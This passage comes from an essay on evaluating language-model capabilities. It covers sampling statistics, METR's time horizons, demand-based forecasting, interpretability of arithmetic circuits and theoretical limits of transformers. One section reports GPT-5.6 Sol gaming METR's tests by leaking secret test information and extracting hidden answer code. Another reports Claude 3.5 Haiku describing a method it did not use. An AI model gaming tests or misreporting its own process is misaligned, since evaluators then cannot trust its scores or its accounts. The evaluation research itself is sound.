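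The 95% interval contains the true rates that would make 170 correct answers out of 200 an unsurprising result. If the true rate were 79.4%, the model would average about 159 correct answers in samples of 200, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much samples typically vary) of 5.7. A result of 170 would be 1.96 standard deviations above that average, and chance produces a result further away than that, in either direction, only about 5% of the time. If the true rate were 89.3%, 170 would be about 1.96 standard deviations below the average. The interval therefore runs from about 79% to 89%. The 95% describes the method. If many firms did the same exercise, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

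A larger sample narrows the interval, but slowly. With 680 correct answers out of 800, again 85%, the interval runs from 82% to 87%. The size of the full set hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so the firm would get almost the same interval if the full set contained five million invoices.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. The firm must draw the invoices at random, since the 200 on top of the pile may all come from one supplier with tidy invoices. The results must also be independent. If the 200 invoices came from 20 suppliers with ten each, and the model always got a supplier's invoices all right or all wrong, the firm would have only 20 independent results. With 17 successes in 20, the interval would run from 64% to 95%. The scoring must be correct, the model must not have seen the answers in training, and the firm must later use the same model with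 the same prompt and harness.

When these assumptions hold, the inference is hard to fault, and Barnett and Thiergart accept it for tasks drawn from the same set. They add that real-world tasks don't come from a standardised set. A model's score on a benchmark of cybersecurity questions helps predict how it will do on similar questions, but helps predict whether it could carry out an actual break-in only if the questions represent that task well.

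An average score is also a poor guide to how a model will do on a particular task, even one from the test set. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on problems from an American mathematics competition. That average gives the same forecast for a very easy problem as for a very hard one. To do better, a tester has to measure something about each task that predicts whether the model will succeed. METR uses the time the task takes a person, and Zhou and colleagues use ratings of what the task demands.

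### Tasks ranked by how long they take people

METR's suite has over 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes. To find the length of a task, METR has skilled people attempt it and averages the times of those who succeed, or makes an estimate if it has no such timings. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

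p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. The fit finds the values of h and b that best match the results. If t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is 50%, so h is the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR calls this the 50% time horizon. The other number, b, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at four hours and b at 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks.

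The horizon measures human working time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, it does not measure how long the model can keep running, and a model might take minutes to finish a task that takes a person four hours.

The curve lets someone forecast success on a software task that METR never ran by estimating how long a person would need. This works to the extent that tasks of the same length are about equally hard for the model. The shape of the curve is also a choice, and Ord and Hamilton fitted different shapes to METR's data. Even an ordinary estimate is rough. METR put the horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours.

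The method ran into trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on its usual harness. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

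| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, even though the model and its output are the same in each row. Much of the difference comes from the longest tasks. When a model completes most of the short tasks, its results on the few long ones largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of these long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

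More data would narrow the intervals but wouldn't remove the disagreement, because each way of scoring cheating measures something different. Counting it as failure measures how often the model completes the task within the rules. This can understate the model's ability, since a model that looked up the answer might have been able to write the program. If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the model passes by any means, which includes a real skill at finding exploits but isn't evidence that the model can write the software.

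Excluding the runs in which the model cheated is closest to Harding and Sharadin's analysis of ability, which discards outputs that were not attempts at the task. But if the model cheats mainly on tasks that it can't solve honestly, the remaining runs are on easier tasks and the estimated horizon is too long. To know how often this happened, evaluators would have to see what the model does on the same tasks when it can't cheat. METR also believes that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats.

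METR does not regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. METR is committed to testing, but its own test was not enough in this case, so it based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

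### Tasks rated by what they demand

Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts them all on a single scale. Zhou and colleagues use 18 scales, because a task can be hard in different ways. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover features that make a task harder without requiring more skill. The volume scale rises with the time a competent person needs, so ten simple additions that must all be right would rate higher than one, even though they require the same level of quantitative reasoning. The atypicality scale rates how rare a task is in books and on the internet, which McCoy and colleagues had found to matter.

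Each scale has a written rubric that describes levels from 0 to 5 or above, with three examples per level. A puzzle about where a child will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (average correlation 0.86).

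Zhou and colleagues then use the questions' ratings to rate the models. To rate a model's knowledge of natural science, they take the questions on which no other demand is rated higher, plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand, and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, which was 4.3 for Meta's Llama-3.1-405B.

The ability score depends less on the choice of questions than an average does. The Llama model got 62% of the science questions right. If a tester repeated each level-5 question 500 times, that average would fall below 40%, but the model's success rate at level 5 would be the same, so its ability score would still be 4.3.

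Comparing a model's ability ratings with a task's demand ratings gives a forecast. If the model's ability is 2 on some scale and the task requires 4, the model will probably fail, and the shortfall on that scale suggests why. Zhou and colleagues train a small statistical model for each language model to make better forecasts. The statistical model takes a question's 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and outputs the probability that the language model will succeed.

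Zhou and colleagues compared these predictors with two more opaque kinds, one based on numerical summaries of the question's text and the other on a language model trained to forecast success. On new questions from familiar tasks, the predictors based on demands separated successes from failures about as well as the best rival. Their probabilities were considerably better calibrated, meaning that questions with a forecast of, say, 70% came closer to a 70% success rate. Their advantage over the best rival was larger, and substantial, on tasks and whole benchmarks kept out of their training. These cases matter for generality because simple sampling offers no forecast for a task outside the set.

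The result is encouraging for defenders of testing, and it partly supplies the list of relevant task properties that Voudouris and colleagues found missing. But the new benchmarks, like the old ones, were collections of written questions from AI research. Most of them required no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds, so the method has rarely been used to predict success on tasks that do. Such ratings may also miss quirks that no person would expect, such as the lower scores on sums whose digits merely suggest a long carry.

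### One set of tasks and one harness

Both methods estimate performance on tasks that nobody ran, but the estimates still depend on the harness and the tasks used to make them. METR's horizon is for software tasks, and a model with an 11-hour horizon on those may have a much shorter one for planning a wedding.

The harness can matter just as much. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of security flaws of a common type. Other researchers then built a better harness, and the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when allowed several. The extra attempts alone explain part of the rise from 71% to 100%, since a model with an independent 71% chance on each try would succeed at least once in four tries about 99% of the time.

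All three percentages are correct for their own set-ups, and which one matters depends on the reader's purpose. A security team should plan for the highest, because attackers can choose their own harness and try again when they fail. A customer who will use an ordinary chatbot, once per question, needs a test of that chatbot with one attempt per question.

Defenders of testing can accept all of this and ask only that the test match the use. The accounting firm met this condition by sampling its own invoices. Its estimate of 79% to 89% holds for last year's invoices and for the model version and prompt it tested. If a large supplier changes its invoice layout, or the developer updates the model, the firm has to draw a new sample or find another reason to expect the same result.

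## The case for examining the trained model's internals

The accounting firm can't tell from a score of 85% whether the model will handle a new invoice layout, because models that find the amount due in different ways might get the same score on last year's invoices. The firm could make a good guess if it knew which method its model uses. A model that looks for the figure next to the words "amount due" should handle most layouts, but one that takes the last number on the page will fail when a supplier prints a telephone number at the bottom.

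Some researchers conclude that a capability claim should rest on the computation the trained model performs, because they find general theory too loose and behaviour too ambiguous. The circuit results don't rule out a forward pass that multiplies numbers of any length, but they cover every possible setting of the weights, so they don't establish whether a particular model multiplies. Behaviour is ambiguous because different computations can produce the same answers. Millière and Buckner add that writing out all of a model's arithmetic would not help, since the result would be an enormous formula that is correct but explains nothing. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to describe the steps from input to output in terms people can follow, and they check the description by altering the model.

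### What a model does, what it encodes and what it uses

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), separates three levels of evidence and illustrates them with a story from child psychology. Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is out. The question is where Maxi will look for it.

At the behavioural level, a tester asks the model a question and marks the answer. "Blue" is correct, but a model could output it either because it tracks what Maxi believes or because its training data contained many copies of this well-known test.

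The representational level concerns what the model's activations encode. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text, unlike the weights, which stay the same for every text. Researchers train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict from the activations where Maxi thinks the chocolate is. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the activations carry that information.

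At the mechanistic level, researchers change a model's activations to encode the green cupboard as the believed location. If the model now answers "green", it was probably using the encoded belief to answer. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind by Zhu and colleagues on two small models. Probes could distinguish a character's belief from the facts known to the reader, and shifting the activations along the directions the probes had found changed how well the models answered questions about beliefs.

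A successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe decodes. Millière and Buckner give the analogy of throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use the word. A probe can also compute the answer itself. When a model reads "62 × 79", its activations must contain some information about both numbers, and a powerful enough probe could learn to multiply them. It would then output 4898 whether or not the model had computed the product.

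Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet probes recovered the position of the pieces from its activations. The probes were complex enough to raise a real worry that they had computed the board themselves. But when the researchers edited the board encoded in the activations, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board and not on the real one. Neel Nanda and others later found that a much simpler probe was enough, as long as it classified each piece as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

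The simplest intervention is ablation, which means switching off part of the network and seeing what gets worse. Ablation is imprecise because a single neuron usually helps encode many unrelated things. Activation patching is more precise. Researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", but replace one component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that the model uses to choose the capital. A specific wrong answer like this is much better evidence than a lower score, since almost any damage will lower the score.

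### A network that adds by turning around a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the most complete account of a trained transformer's procedure in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition in which numbers wrap around at 113, as hours on a clock do at 12, so 50 + 80 gives 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those, getting them all right but doing badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a kind of delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

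By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network adds two numbers, a and b:

1. It converts each number into angles. It does this at five "frequencies", which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the number 50 becomes 14 × 50/113 turns of a circle. The vector for 50 holds the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. It adds the angles. The attention layer and the small network after it compute the cosine of the combined angle from the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and use a similar identity for the sine. A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so the wrapping around at 113 takes care of itself.
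3. For every possible answer c, it turns back by the angle for c and takes the cosine of what is left. If c is right, nothing is left and the cosine is 1.
4. It adds up the cosines from the five frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

A single frequency would not separate the right answer well from the wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 gives an angle of almost exactly a whole number of turns, so it scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The other frequencies have their near misses at different wrong answers. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the answer that is off by 8 totals about 1.4.

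Nanda and colleagues then tested the account by changing parts of the network's computation. They replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while keeping only those five reduced the original loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

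Running all 12,769 pairs takes moments, so a tester doesn't need this account to measure the network's accuracy. The account is more useful for explaining why the network succeeds on pairs it never saw, and for showing what tests missed during training. The circular procedure took shape between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, when accuracy on new pairs was still low. Someone who tested the network late in that period would have concluded that it had only memorised, although much of the general procedure was already in the weights. The test score improved afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

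Unlike a theorem about transformers, an account of one network's weights covers only that network, so researchers have to check whether another network works the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a common description of how networks learn modular addition, but it also cites earlier findings that different training settings led to different mechanisms.

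Failing to find a procedure is also weak evidence that there isn't one. Researchers looked for the same few frequencies in networks that multiply (again with numbers that wrap around) and found a jumble of all frequencies, which suggested a messier method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they had analysed the networks in a way that suits addition. The paper finds that these networks turn multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. For example, if numbers wrap around at 7, then 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so adding the exponents gives 6 × 4 = 3⁷, which is 3. Describing the numbers by their exponents revealed a few clear frequencies.

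### How a commercial model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic examined a much larger system, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. Each of its neurons responds to many unrelated things, so they built a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million "features", units that are each active on few texts and often correspond to something people can name. They traced which features influenced an answer, treated the result as a hypothesis, and tested it by altering the original model.

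When the model adds 36 and 59, it follows two routes at once. One is approximate. Its features respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60, and they indicate a total near 92. The other route uses only the last digits. One of its features responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. The model combines the two results and answers 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

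When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. People learn this method at school, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately. An evaluator who wants to know which procedure a model followed therefore can't rely on the model's own description.

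Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for 6 and 9 active in text that did not ask for a sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, and volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995. This is good evidence that the model reuses the same arithmetic in very different kinds of text, which a benchmark of written sums would not reveal.

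Finding that a model adds by combining a rough total with a last digit doesn't show that it adds reliably. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so the rough total has to be within 5 of the true one for the last digit to pick out the right answer. If this account is right, many of the model's wrong answers on such sums should be off by exactly 10, which a tester could check. The account is also little evidence of how the model handles longer numbers. Van Duijn and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and others, who found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many rules that each handle a narrow pattern. If so, success on some sums is weak evidence that the model will succeed on sums that need other rules.

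### From an explanation to a guarantee

If researchers know how a network works, they should be able to prove something about its accuracy without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this with 151 small transformers that each output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. In these networks, attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number that is one smaller, and the network then copies the number with the most weight.

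Each proof uses a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a lower bound on its accuracy. Where the explanation doesn't determine what a part of the network does, the program has to assume the worst case. A better explanation leaves fewer such gaps. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | What it relies on | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Running all 16.8 million possible inputs | 99.92% | About 141 trillion |
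| Cubic | Splitting the network into three paths and checking each path | 95.31% | About 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | Also using the explanation of how the paths work | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof takes even less computation, but its guarantee is much weaker because the explanation it uses is only approximately true of the networks. Some proofs that relied even more on simplifications guaranteed almost nothing.

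Gross and colleagues identify the compounding of small unexplained errors as a key challenge for short proofs of this kind. Suppose that ten parts of a network each push a score up or down by 1, in no pattern that anyone understands. If the pushes are independent, they will typically add up to about 3 in one direction or the other. But if nobody has shown that they are independent, a proof has to allow for the worst case, which is 10. In a network with thousands of parts, the worst case is so large that the proof guarantees very little, even if the network is almost always right.

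For these small networks, a random sample would be more informative in practice. As with multiplication, 300 right answers in a row would suggest accuracy above 99%, compared with the cubic proof's 95.31%, though there is a small chance that the sample is misleading. A proof also needs a formal definition of the right answer, so the method can't be applied to condolence letters. At present it may be most useful for grading explanations, a use that *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes. Two research groups with rival accounts of a network can each turn their account into a proof, and the better account should guarantee higher accuracy with less computation.

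### How much a passed test should change our minds

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, an abstract for a 2026 conference talk, argues that how much a test result tells us depends on what we already know about the test-taker. This offers a reason to demand more than correct answers from a language model, even though people readily conclude from a child's correct answers that the child can add.

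Suppose that a model either has a general procedure for addition or relies on a shortcut, such as matching questions to similar ones in its training data. Bayes' rule says how a result should change the odds between these two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × P(result if general) / P(result if shortcut)

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the abstract. Suppose a model is equally likely to have a general procedure or a shortcut. It would pass a certain test with probability 0.95 if it had the general procedure, and 0.80 if it had the shortcut, which handles most ordinary questions. If the model passes, the odds that it has the general procedure become 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19 to 1, so the probability rises from 50% to only 54%.

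Now suppose that researchers alter an activation that they think encodes the last digit of one number, and the answer changes exactly as the general procedure implies. Assume that the probability of this result is 0.70 if the model has the general procedure, since the tools often fail to detect it, and 0.05 if the model uses a shortcut. The result then raises the odds that the model has the general procedure by a factor of 14, to about 16.6 to 1, and the probability from 54% to 94%.

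For a child, the first test would have been much stronger evidence. Children can't memorise millions of worked sums, so a child with only a shortcut might pass with a probability of 0.10. Passing would then raise our confidence from 50% to 90%. The abstract makes the general point that decades of psychology, neuroscience and evolutionary biology limit the ways a person might plausibly be solving a problem. Psychologists also know a good deal about what else affects the result, such as attention and working memory, and can allow for it. Researchers know much less about the strategies language models learn, or about how the wording of a prompt and the splitting of words into tokens affect their answers.

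More tests of the same kind add little evidence that a model has learned a general method, because a shortcut that handles one set of ordinary sums will probably handle the next. If the chance of passing each test is 0.95 with the general method and 0.80 with a shortcut, ten passes would raise the probability that the model has learned the method from 50% to about 85%, but only if the results were independent. The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case called Blockhead, a machine that passes any test of conversation because it has a stored reply for everything.

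### Tests that a shortcut would fail

The Bayesian argument compares a good intervention with a poor test, but defenders of testing can design a better test. Suppose a model using a general procedure would pass with probability 0.90, and one using the shortcut would pass with probability 0.05. A pass then raises the probability that the model uses the general procedure from 50% to 95%, without anyone looking inside it. McCoy and colleagues' ciphers are a test of this kind, because a shortcut learned from the common shifts fails on the rare ones.

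Van Duijn and colleagues describe another example, in which Vafa and others trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, which suggested they had learned the street map. But when the researchers introduced unlikely but valid detours, performance collapsed, and a map reconstructed from the models' predictions was full of streets that could not exist. The researchers found this entirely from the models' outputs.

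This reply seems right but incomplete, because a tester can only design a test for a shortcut she has thought of. Someone who had never considered that a model might combine a rough total with a last digit would have no reason to look for mistakes of exactly 10. Looking inside a model can suggest which tests to run, and those tests can cover far more cases than anyone could trace by hand.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), the philosophers Friedman and Duede argue that the labels researchers attach to activations are too fragile to support conclusions about what a model believes, wants or intends. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones may be detecting truth or what experts widely believe, because the two nearly coincide in most datasets. Some probes of this kind stopped working when the sentences contained a negation. To tell such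 labels apart, researchers have to see how the model behaves with different prompts, tools and earlier conversation.

They borrow an example from neuroscience. Certain fish sense their surroundings with a weak electric field. Scientists studied how the fish's nervous system handles electrical signals by applying signals to the whole body. The scientists didn't realise that signals from prey reach only a small patch of the body until they watched the fish hunt. When they then applied signals to just a small patch, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

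The objection has more force against labels such as "true" than against labels such as "ends in 6". Lindsey and colleagues could run 10,000 sums and see exactly which ones activate a feature. But this also supports Friedman and Duede's main point, because mechanistic evidence depends on behavioural evidence. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and they judge an intervention mainly by what the altered model outputs.

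Mistaken labels also weaken the Bayesian case. The figure of 0.05 was based on the assumption that a model using a shortcut would rarely respond to the intervention as predicted. If researchers have misread the activation, or report only the interventions that worked, the true figure might be 0.35. The intervention would then double the odds instead of multiplying them by 14, and the final probability would be 70%, not 94%. Nobody has measured these probabilities for real models, so the argument shows why an intervention can be stronger evidence than an ordinary test, but not that it usually is.

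### What researchers could explain by 2026

Most of the detailed accounts cover narrow skills. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that theirs took a great deal of manual work on a small network with one simple task. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as a biased sample of successes. They say that even in these examples they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their replacement model leaves part of the computation unexplained and takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attends to one word and not another.

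In their textbook, van Duijn and colleagues regard mechanistic evidence as the strongest but scarcest kind for claims about a model's cognition. They find that most of it concerns models' internal representations of the world, mainly in restricted settings such as board games. Mechanistic evidence is scarce partly because researchers need access to a model's weights, which limits most of them to small models. Developers can study their own leading models, but outsiders then have difficulty replicating the results.

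Almost no mechanistic evidence exists about agents, and the textbook's survey lists none about their understanding of language, the world or other minds. Yet agents that work for hours with tools are the systems whose abilities are hardest to judge from a few tests. The textbook describes an experiment that could help settle whether agents use what they encode about other minds. Researchers would alter an agent's encoded beliefs about its partners during a cooperative card game and see whether its play changed. The authors know of no one who has run this experiment.

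## Whether theoretical limits predict which tasks models fail

Researchers can explain the internals of only a few models, so most people who claim that a language model cannot do something rely on a theory or a failed test. A theory can support such a claim only if models fail on the tasks it predicts are hard. It must also predict that some tasks are easy, because a theory that predicted every task was hard would correctly predict every failure but be useless for identifying which tasks models fail.

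In October 2026 Altabaa and colleagues published a comparison that checks both requirements. They applied seven theories of what transformers can do to the same 19 tasks, then tested transformers on those tasks. C-RASP, the most accurate theory, predicted most of what small transformers learned. On commercial models, every theory did worse than always predicting failure.

### Seven theories, nineteen tasks and three experiments

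Each theory replaces the transformer with something simpler that mathematicians can reason about. In the TC0 theory, a task is hard if no fixed-depth circuit with threshold gates solves it. Another theory uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs can count how many earlier tokens have some property and compare the counts. A C-RASP program can check whether at least half the bits in a string are 1 by counting, but no single program can look up the symbol at any requested position in a string of any length. Real attention can pick out different tokens depending on what it is matching, while C-RASP's version weighs all earlier tokens equally.

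The tasks are small formal puzzles, such as checking whether all the bits in a string are 1, identifying the symbol at a given position, adding binary numbers, tracking nested brackets, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Altabaa and colleagues chose them partly because the theories conflict on them, so they are not a sample of what people ask chatbots to do. Where nobody had worked out what a theory implied for a task, the researchers proved it themselves.

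They ran three experiments:

1. Learning from examples. They trained four-layer transformers from scratch on inputs of one size, anywhere from 8 to 256, and tested them on new inputs of the same size. They varied the number of training examples from 256 to 65,536 and repeated every run five times. A task counted as easy if at least one run solved it at size 256.
2. Length generalisation. They trained transformers on inputs up to size 32 and tested them up to size 256. They tried 27 designs, combining three network sizes with nine ways of encoding each token's position. A task counted as easy if a single trained network solved it at every size tested.
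3. Pretrained models. They gave the tasks to GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a description and three solved examples. They switched chain of thought off, because the theories concern a single forward pass. A task counted as easy if any one model solved it at size 128.

"Solved" means a score of at least 90% after a correction for guessing,

(a − b) / (1 − b)

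where a is the accuracy and b is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. When yes and no are equally likely, b is 50%, so a network has to get 95% of the questions right.

Addition and the bracket tasks have long answers, and the researchers neither corrected for length nor gave partial credit. The sum of two 128-bit numbers has 129 bits, so a model whose errors were independent would need about 99.92% accuracy on each bit to pass.

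The theories cover inputs of every length, and no experiment can test them all, so the table uses a 90% score at the largest size as a proxy. A different cut-off would change some grades. For instance, the small transformers solved brackets of unlimited depth up to 64 pairs, which the table counts as a failure. On the other hand, a task counts as easy if just one run out of many does well.

### How often the theories were right

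The table shows how many outcomes each theory matched. Altabaa and colleagues do not report the last row, but it follows from counting the tasks that transformers failed.

| Theory | How it pictures a transformer | Learning from examples (of 19) | Length generalisation (of 16) | Pretrained models (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | A program that counts earlier tokens | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | Attention heads that each look at exactly one earlier token | 15 | 10 | 11 |
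| AC0 | A fixed-depth circuit without threshold gates | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | A text whose earlier part can send only a little information to the later part | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | A fixed-depth circuit with threshold gates | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | Many machines that exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | A network that has trouble learning answers that one changed bit would overturn | 6 (of 9) | 5 (of 6) | 2 (of 7) |
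| Always "hard" | – | 11 | 10 | 15 |

On small transformers, C-RASP clearly outperformed a baseline that labels every task "hard", but no theory did so on pretrained models. Those models failed 15 of the 17 tasks, so always predicting failure would have been correct on three more tasks than C-RASP.

That forecaster would do badly on shorter inputs or easier tasks, and could never explain a result. But a theory that scores lower than the forecaster on these tasks gives no reason to trust its predictions about a commercial model over a blanket guess.

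The theorem behind TC0 only rules tasks out, but the table counts every task it does not rule out as "easy", so TC0's low scores are not evidence against the theorem. Only two of the 19 tasks count as hard under TC0. Both are about whether a path connects two points in a network, one with one-way links and one with two-way links. Transformers failed both tasks in all three experiments. Both predictions of failure were therefore correct, but the theorem does not cover the other 17 tasks, and transformers failed many of those too.

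Across all seven theories in the first experiment, "hard" predictions were right more often than "easy" ones. Of the 40 "hard" predictions, 34 (85%) were right, compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" predictions (57%). Both kinds did better than the base rates, since 58% of the tasks were hard and 42% were easy.

On pretrained models, 38 of the 40 "hard" predictions were right. That is 95%, but 88% of the tasks were failures anyway, so learning that a theory calls a task hard should barely change anyone's forecast. The "easy" predictions were right in 11 cases out of 69. (The theories overlap a good deal, so these are not 40 or 83 independent pieces of evidence.)

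### Right and wrong for unexpected reasons

The totals don't show why a prediction was right or wrong. Theory appears to succeed on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The C-RASP, star-free, AC0 and sensitivity criteria all predict that parity is hard, and transformers failed it in every experiment.

But the first three call it hard because, in their view, the architecture cannot express a solution for every length. That can't be why the small transformers failed on strings of eight bits. There are only 256 such strings, so a training set of 65,536 examples contains each one about 256 times. A look-up table with 256 entries would solve the task, and the network had about three million weights in which to store one. It still got only 49.7% to 59.1% of its training examples right.

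In 2024 Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proposed a reason why training itself would fail. They argued that transformers have trouble learning functions with high average sensitivity. A function's average sensitivity is the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over random inputs. For the parity of 101 bits it is 101, because flipping any bit changes whether the number of ones is odd or even. For the majority of 101 bits it is only about 8, because flipping one bit can change the answer only when the count is almost tied.

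Hahn and Rofin proved that a network computing a highly sensitive function is also sensitive to small changes in its weights. Good settings of the weights are therefore isolated points surrounded by bad ones, so an algorithm that improves the weights in small steps is unlikely to find them. Altabaa and colleagues suspect this theory is the closest to the real cause.

At every size, small transformers learned Majority, the task of deciding whether at least half the bits are 1, and generalised to strings eight times longer than any in training. The task is nevertheless hard under AC0, star-free and BAPO, because attention in all three can select only a limited number of tokens and so cannot count over the whole text. These theories leave out averaging over many tokens at once, which real attention does well.

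Pretrained models could compute majority on short strings but failed at 128 bits. The table is wrong to count this failure as a correct prediction for AC0, star-free and BAPO. If a four-layer transformer can learn the task, a fixed limit on transformers can't explain why GPT-5 fails it. Altabaa and colleagues list other possible causes, including how the model splits text into tokens, what its training data contained, and the effect of learning many tasks at once.

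C-RASP's clearest wrong prediction was on one-hop induction. The task is to take the last symbol in a string, find its previous occurrence, and report the symbol that came next. In "c a d b a c d a", the last symbol is a, the previous a is in fifth place, and the answer is c. This look-up requires attention that depends on content, and C-RASP is the only theory of the seven under which the task is hard. Small transformers learned it, and 5 of the 27 designs generalised to size 256.

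Altabaa and colleagues also prove how much C-RASP loses by leaving this out. To retrieve one of 2^m stored items, a single attention head needs vectors of m + 2 numbers, while a C-RASP program needs a number of counting steps that grows as 2^m/m. For about a million items (m = 20), the attention head needs 22 numbers in each vector, and the C-RASP program needs on the order of 50,000 counting steps.

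Pretrained models also failed one-hop induction at size 128, even though interpretability researchers have found circuits that perform this operation, called induction heads, in language models of many sizes. Perhaps a model uses the circuit to continue repeated text but not to follow a written description of the same operation. If so, neither a model's architecture nor a list of its circuits is enough to predict its score.

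Chaining look-ups was much harder to learn. Small transformers succeeded with two hops only at size 8 and never succeeded with three, although both tasks are easy under every applicable theory except C-RASP.

### What changed when GPT-5 could reason

Altabaa and colleagues reran the same prompts on GPT-5 with chain of thought set to medium. It solved most of the tasks at size 128, including parity, majority and both of the path-finding tasks that TC0 rules out. The theorem covers only one forward pass, so this result doesn't contradict it. But the result makes the limits much less useful for predicting what customers will see, since most customers can leave reasoning on.

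GPT-5 still failed at binary addition, at the bracket tasks, and at looking up three bits and checking whether all were 1. None of the theories explains these failures. A person would find the last task far easier than finding a path through a network of 128 points.

Some of the remaining failures may be due mainly to how the models were tested. In the bracket tasks, the model had to list every symbol that could legally come next after each part of the string, and Altabaa and colleagues think this format probably caused the errors. GPT-5 also ran out of tokens on between 3% and 25% of the questions, depending on how the numbers were written. Excluding those answers would raise its accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some middle sizes, but its accuracy on addition at size 128 would still not exceed the 90% threshold.

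### A rule that similarity cannot supply

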